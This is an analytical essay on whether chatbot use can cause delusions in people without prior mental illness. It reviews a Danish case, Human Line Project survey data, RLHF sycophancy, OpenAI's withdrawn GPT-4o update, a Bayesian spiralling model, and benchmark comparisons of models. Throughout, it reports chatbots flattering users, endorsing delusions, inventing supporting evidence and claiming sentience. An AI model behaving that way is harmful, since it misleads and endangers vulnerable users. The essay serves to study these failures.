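The patient told Weekendavisen that without ChatGPT "it would never have happened". The report's two authors write that they "fully agree", but concede in the same paragraph that they can't know what would have happened if he hadn't used it.

He was under strain. Besides the thesis, a close relative was dying, both of his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. In the stress-vulnerability model, that could be enough to bring on a first episode in someone with a modest predisposition. He was also at an age when bipolar disorder often starts. Every year some young Danes with no psychiatric history become manic, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT. His case became known because a newspaper was looking for Danes like him, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

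The order of events suggests that the chatbot contributed to his illness. By his account, he began writing to it intensively about a month before his family noticed any change, so the heavy use doesn't look like a symptom of mania. It could still have been an early symptom, since uploading 200 pages of diary to a chatbot might be a sign of unusual energy. He also named ChatGPT as a source of his ideas on the day he arrived, long before he read about other cases, so he didn't get that explanation from the newspaper.

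His recovery is limited evidence about whether ChatGPT caused the episode. If the delusions had faded soon after he stopped using it, that would suggest a link, but the report doesn't give the date he stopped, and manic episodes usually end anyway. Seven months is also too short to rule out a recurrence, since many people who have one manic episode go on to have more, sometimes years later. Another episode without a chatbot would suggest that bipolar disorder was the main cause of the first, while ten healthy years would make the chatbot a more likely cause.

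The report doesn't separate the mania from the delusions. The log is good evidence about the delusions, because the Herd and the stock market method developed in the conversations and ChatGPT defended them to the end. But nobody can tell from one patient whether he would have become manic that spring anyway, perhaps with different delusions.

This uncertainty matters less for version (b) than it seems to, because "AI psychosis" covers delusions that worsen during chatbot use as well as those that begin with it. A man with no prior mental illness whose delusions ChatGPT at least reinforced and prolonged is a counterexample, even if he would have become manic anyway. A defender could reply that the mania was itself the prior illness, but then "prior" would mean a few weeks at most. Version (c), which requires an identifiable vulnerability, still holds if having two seriously ill parents and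 a dying relative counts as severe stress, which it reasonably might.

### The Human Line Project's 60 per cent

People with a supposedly clean history are easier to find outside medical journals, but their histories are harder to check. *Lost in Delusion*, which draws its cases from journalism and legal filings as well as medicine, includes a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum "with no prior psychiatric incidents". He developed grandiose delusions after severe sleep loss and more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours. The largest collection of such accounts belongs to the Human Line Project, a support group founded in March 2025 by Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec.

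According to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), Brisson started the group after a relative with no history of mental health issues spent weeks talking to ChatGPT, came to believe he had created a sentient AI, and ended up in hospital. Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit, and ten replied in the first week. One of the people he contacted, Allan Brooks, later became the group's first employee. By November 2025 the group had documented more than 240 cases.

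Irish Tech News quotes a March 2026 Guardian article about the group: "More than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness." It is not clear whether this figure counts only people who were themselves affected. If it does, most of them had been well. But in January the group had around 200 members, according to Michigan Public, and some were friends and relatives of those affected, whose own mental health has no bearing on why someone else became deluded.

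*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a different picture, based on 185 reports from the group's own questionnaires, collected between August 2025 and February 2026. Brisson is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London coded and analysed the reports independently. In 95 reports, people described harm to themselves. The other 90 came from relatives, partners, friends or others describing harm to another person.

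| | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | All (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 52 (54.7%) | 8 (8.9%) | 60 (32.4%) |
| Earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder | 8 (8.4%) | 3 (3.3%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Earlier diagnosis of a neurodevelopmental condition | 21 (22.1%) | 2 (2.2%) | 23 (12.4%) |
| Delusions | 46 (48.4%) | 56 (62.2%) | 102 (55.1%) |
| Apparent first presentation of a new mental illness | 30 (31.6%) | 53 (58.9%) | 83 (44.9%) |

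The last column shows that 32.4 per cent had a psychiatric diagnosis, but some of the other 125 people may also have had one. Of those 125, 82 come from second-hand reports, and the second-hand form never asked about diagnoses. It asked for such things as age, country, the chatbot and the type of harm, and had a box for describing how the person had changed after connecting with the AI. A wife filling it in would have had to mention her husband's old depression unprompted. Eight people did mention a diagnosis, and the total counts the other 82 cases as having none.

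Treating everyone without a recorded diagnosis as having none gives a share of 67.6 per cent, which would fit the Human Line Project's figure of "more than 60%". It is unclear whether the project calculated its figure this way. Among people who wrote about themselves, 45.3 per cent (43 of 95) had no recorded diagnosis.

The number of people with no prior mental illness is probably lower than 43. The researchers counted a diagnosis only if the report clearly mentioned one, so the 43 include anyone who skipped the question or answered vaguely. Some may also have had an undiagnosed illness. The table separately lists 21 people with neurodevelopmental diagnoses, a category that includes ADHD. If none of them also had a psychiatric diagnosis, only 22 of the 95 people would have neither kind of diagnosis.

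The figures count more strongly against version (a). Only eight of the 95 first-hand reporters mentioned a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so at least 38 of the 46 whose reports described delusions did not. Eight in 95 is about 8 per cent, still well above the 1 per cent or so of people who develop schizophrenia, even allowing for the other psychotic disorders in the count. This fits the idea that prior psychosis raises the risk but isn't necessary. However, the figures depend on what people chose to write, and someone may leave out a psychotic episode from embarrassment or because they never accepted the diagnosis. The raters also had trouble judging delusions from short accounts. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

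They agreed even less, at 0.35, on whether a report described a new mental illness. Second-hand reports seemed to describe one almost twice as often as first-hand reports did. This may be because relatives know less about earlier troubles, or because people who have just had a severe first episode are less able to fill in a form themselves. Someone with a new illness wasn't necessarily well before, either. Ms. A would count as having a new illness even though she already had three diagnoses.

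### Who fills in the form

Self-selection also makes the group's numbers less reliable. The group looks for people who already blame a chatbot, and offers them support and contact with lawyers and journalists. A family whose son has had schizophrenia for ten years may see his latest delusions as another relapse and never write in, while a family whose healthy father suddenly believes he has awakened a machine will search for an explanation. That would inflate the share of people with no history of mental illness. The bias could also run the other way if people who already have a diagnosis are more used to discussing their mental health online.

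For this reason, neither the 60 per cent nor the 45 per cent figure can be applied to everyone with "AI psychosis" or used to estimate a healthy user's risk. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as "preliminary signal detection" and don't claim to establish prevalence or cause. Cases without known risk factors were a minority in the Astral Codex Ten reader survey, which is less affected by this problem because it did not announce its topic.

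The individual accounts could still be true even though the people who gave them were self-selected. Several of the 43 first-hand reporters without a recorded diagnosis may be like the Danish student, and one such case would be enough to show that "AI psychosis" does not only affect people with prior mental illness. The King's researchers cannot check, because the group removed names and contact details before handing over the reports. Someone would have to go back to these people and, with their consent, take a proper history, ask their families, and read the chats.

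## Whether sycophancy can mislead people who are not ill

If chatbots only amplify illness, a healthy person who reasons well could talk to a flattering chatbot for weeks without coming to believe anything outlandish. Researchers can test parts of this idea without knowing anyone's medical history. Most of their work concerns sycophancy of the kind ChatGPT showed towards Allan Brooks.

### Why chatbots agree too much

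A language model first learns to predict text. Companies then usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers by predicting those preferences. The company then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often.

If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their preferences learns to score agreement highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the next step, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose a user says something false, and before this training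 the model would agree 30 per cent of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and β is 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the chatbot agrees 54 per cent of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 76 per cent of the time. The effect is tiny if the model almost never agreed with the falsehood before this training.

An update to GPT-4o, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

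The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. By Sunday 27 April it had seen the problem and changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

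The withdrawn update can't explain Brooks's case, because he asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, eight days after the rollback began. The flattery he received presumably came from the earlier version, which OpenAI had restored because it was more balanced.

### A perfectly rational user

A common explanation of delusional spirals is that constant agreement turns a suspicion into a conviction. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

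1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60 per cent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2/5 chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whatever reply best supports what she just said, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two headlines at random.
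4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

She would expect a reply to support the claim that vaccines are dangerous with probability 3/5 if the claim were true and 2/5 if it were false. Each such reply therefore multiplies her odds on this false belief by 1.5, and each contrary reply divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, one confirming reply raises her confidence in the belief to 60 per cent. Her confidence reaches 98.9 per cent when confirming replies outnumber contrary ones by eleven, and 99.2 per cent when they outnumber them by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic at 99 per cent.

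With an impartial chatbot this hardly ever happens. Three in five replies support the truth, and the chance that the falsehood ever gets twelve replies ahead is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8 per cent. A sycophantic chatbot's replies depend on what she already thinks. If π is 1/2, 45 per cent of them support the falsehood when she is undecided, and 65 per cent do when she is 90 per cent sure of it. Once she is more than 60 per cent sure, her error tends to grow, and two replies supporting the falsehood at the start are enough to take her past that level.

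Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. The rate of false certainty rose with π and was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1. At π = 1 it reached 0.5, because the replies then contain no information about vaccines. The user becomes certain of whichever view she leans towards early on, and half the time that view is wrong. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled some users, but fewer of them.

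They then tried a chatbot that could choose which true headlines to report but could not invent any. False certainty became less common, but it still increased with π. At least one of the two headlines will favour the falsehood 64 per cent of the time, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will then always report one that does to a user who says that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot will report a headline that supports this user only 40 per cent of the time.

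Warning the user helped more. A user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated how sycophantic it was as she went along, reached false certainty much less often. The rate of false certainty was still above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then declined from 0.6 onwards because such heavy flattery is easy to detect. The truth-only chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that invented claims, probably because selective truth is harder to spot.

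It is uncertain how sycophantic real chatbots are on this scale. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50 to 70 per cent, based on a study by Fanous and others. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the models in that study switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. If only those switches count as sycophancy, π is closer to 15 per cent, where the simulated effect is much weaker.

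### What the model leaves out

Even odds are a high starting probability for an outlandish belief. A user who initially gave the idea that reality is a simulation one chance in a thousand would need 29 net confirming replies instead of 12. She would also nearly always say that she doubted it, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree with her doubts. So the model explains how a half-believed idea becomes a firm belief, but not why someone half believes it to begin with. A defender of the vulnerability view could say that illness explains the half-belief. But Ragy Girgis, the Columbia psychiatrist, thinks most people are partly convinced of some unusual idea.

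The simulated user talks only to the chatbot, reads nothing else and never ends the conversation. Brooks had other sources, and one of them, Gemini, ended his spiral. Chandra and colleagues argue that real people can't be more robust than an ideal reasoner, but this is true only of people who treat the chatbot's replies as evidence. A stubborn person who ignores most of those replies is much safer, despite reasoning less well.

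The model also does not distinguish a delusion from a confident error. According to *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), definitions of delusion now give more weight to resistance to counter-evidence than to falseness, and the simulated user's belief does not resist counter-evidence. After twelve net confirming replies, twelve net disconfirming replies would bring her back to even odds. She is badly misinformed, which can happen to anyone. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only belief, not other features of "AI psychosis" such as withdrawing from friends.

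### Experiments on ordinary adults

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on 557 people recruited online. They had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it, and then received another example from GPT-5.1, a version of the model behind ChatGPT. When the examples were random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. When GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which examples to give, only 5.9 per cent did, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. Among people whose chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and flattering, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which was no worse than the default, so the choice of examples may matter more than the praise.

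That game took about five minutes, and players had little reason to care about the answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 American adults to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved of their actions, and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them from these effects. The paper also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

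Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, which is the kind of preference that RLHF would reinforce.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible", because the effects persisted after they accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. They don't mention psychiatric history, and some participants must have had a mental illness. But those participants could not have produced the result on their own. The average difference in the live chats was about one point on a seven-point scale, from a starting average of about four. Even if a fifth of the participants had been ill, each of them would have had to move up five points, which would take them past the top of the scale.

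A more serious weakness is that there was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than from flattery making them surer of themselves. Believing that you were right in a quarrel is also very far from believing that you live in a simulation.

### Logs from people who spiralled

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on conversations that did go that far. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them through the Human Line Project. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. By these labels, more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, or more than 70 per cent if each user counts equally. The chatbot attached grand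 significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of messages, and presented itself as sentient in 21.2 per cent.

The 80 per cent figure is high partly because the definition is broad. It includes messages that summarise what the user has just said, as 36.3 per cent did, which a good listener also does. The researchers also had no comparison group. They excluded logs without signs of delusion and did not analyse logs from contented users, so the study cannot show whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter everyone else. If they flatter everyone equally, something else must explain why these 19 spiralled and most users don't.

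Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had written it. Such messages may draw people in, or people who are already absorbed may write more of them. Moore and colleagues didn't have official diagnoses for the 19 people either, so they couldn't tell from the logs how many had been well.

### How newer chatbots respond

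Sycophancy varies a good deal between models. For *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) wrote a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT in which a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. They gave five models none, some or all of this transcript as if it were their own earlier conversation, then sent new messages, such as one about stopping psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting help.

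| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (2024 release) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no transcript to 2.12 with the full transcript. Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer as the transcript got longer. However, these results all come from one invented conversation and, in nearly every case, a single reply to each message.

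*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts from 18 users' real conversations with chatbots. Each tested model wrote a reply at every point where the original chatbot had replied, and GPT-5.1 judged the replies. The table shows the share of replies with delusional content, which includes endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

| Model | Delusional content |
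|---|---|
| Original replies (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |

The original replies score so high partly because the researchers picked excerpts that showed this behaviour. Newer models do not always score better, as GPT-4 Turbo did better than the newer GPT-4o. A model with a low score can still be unsafe. In excerpts about suicide or violence, Qwen3.5-9B discouraged harm only 5.0 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

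Unlike GPT-5.2 in the test with Lee, GPT-5.4 produced more delusional content when it had more of the earlier conversation, perhaps because Lee's story is easier to recognise as a delusion than a real user's. Both tests also used developer interfaces. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that people talk to chatbots through apps, which researchers almost never test.

Every model received the same words from the same users, so users' prior illness can't explain these differences. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 would have given the same person very different encouragement, whatever that person's history. Neither test included live users, so the results don't show whether fewer people become deluded with the safer models.

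These experiments show that a chatbot can strengthen a false belief in someone who is not ill. They don't show whether it can make a healthy person psychotic, since they were not designed to induce psychosis and no ethics committee would allow that. The results are therefore compatible with the view that flattery makes healthy people overconfident about a number puzzle or a quarrel, but that only people who are already ill become psychotic. Evidence on whether a false belief can grow into psychosis in a healthy person, perhaps as they lose sleep and friends because of the conversations, has to come from cases like the Danish student's.
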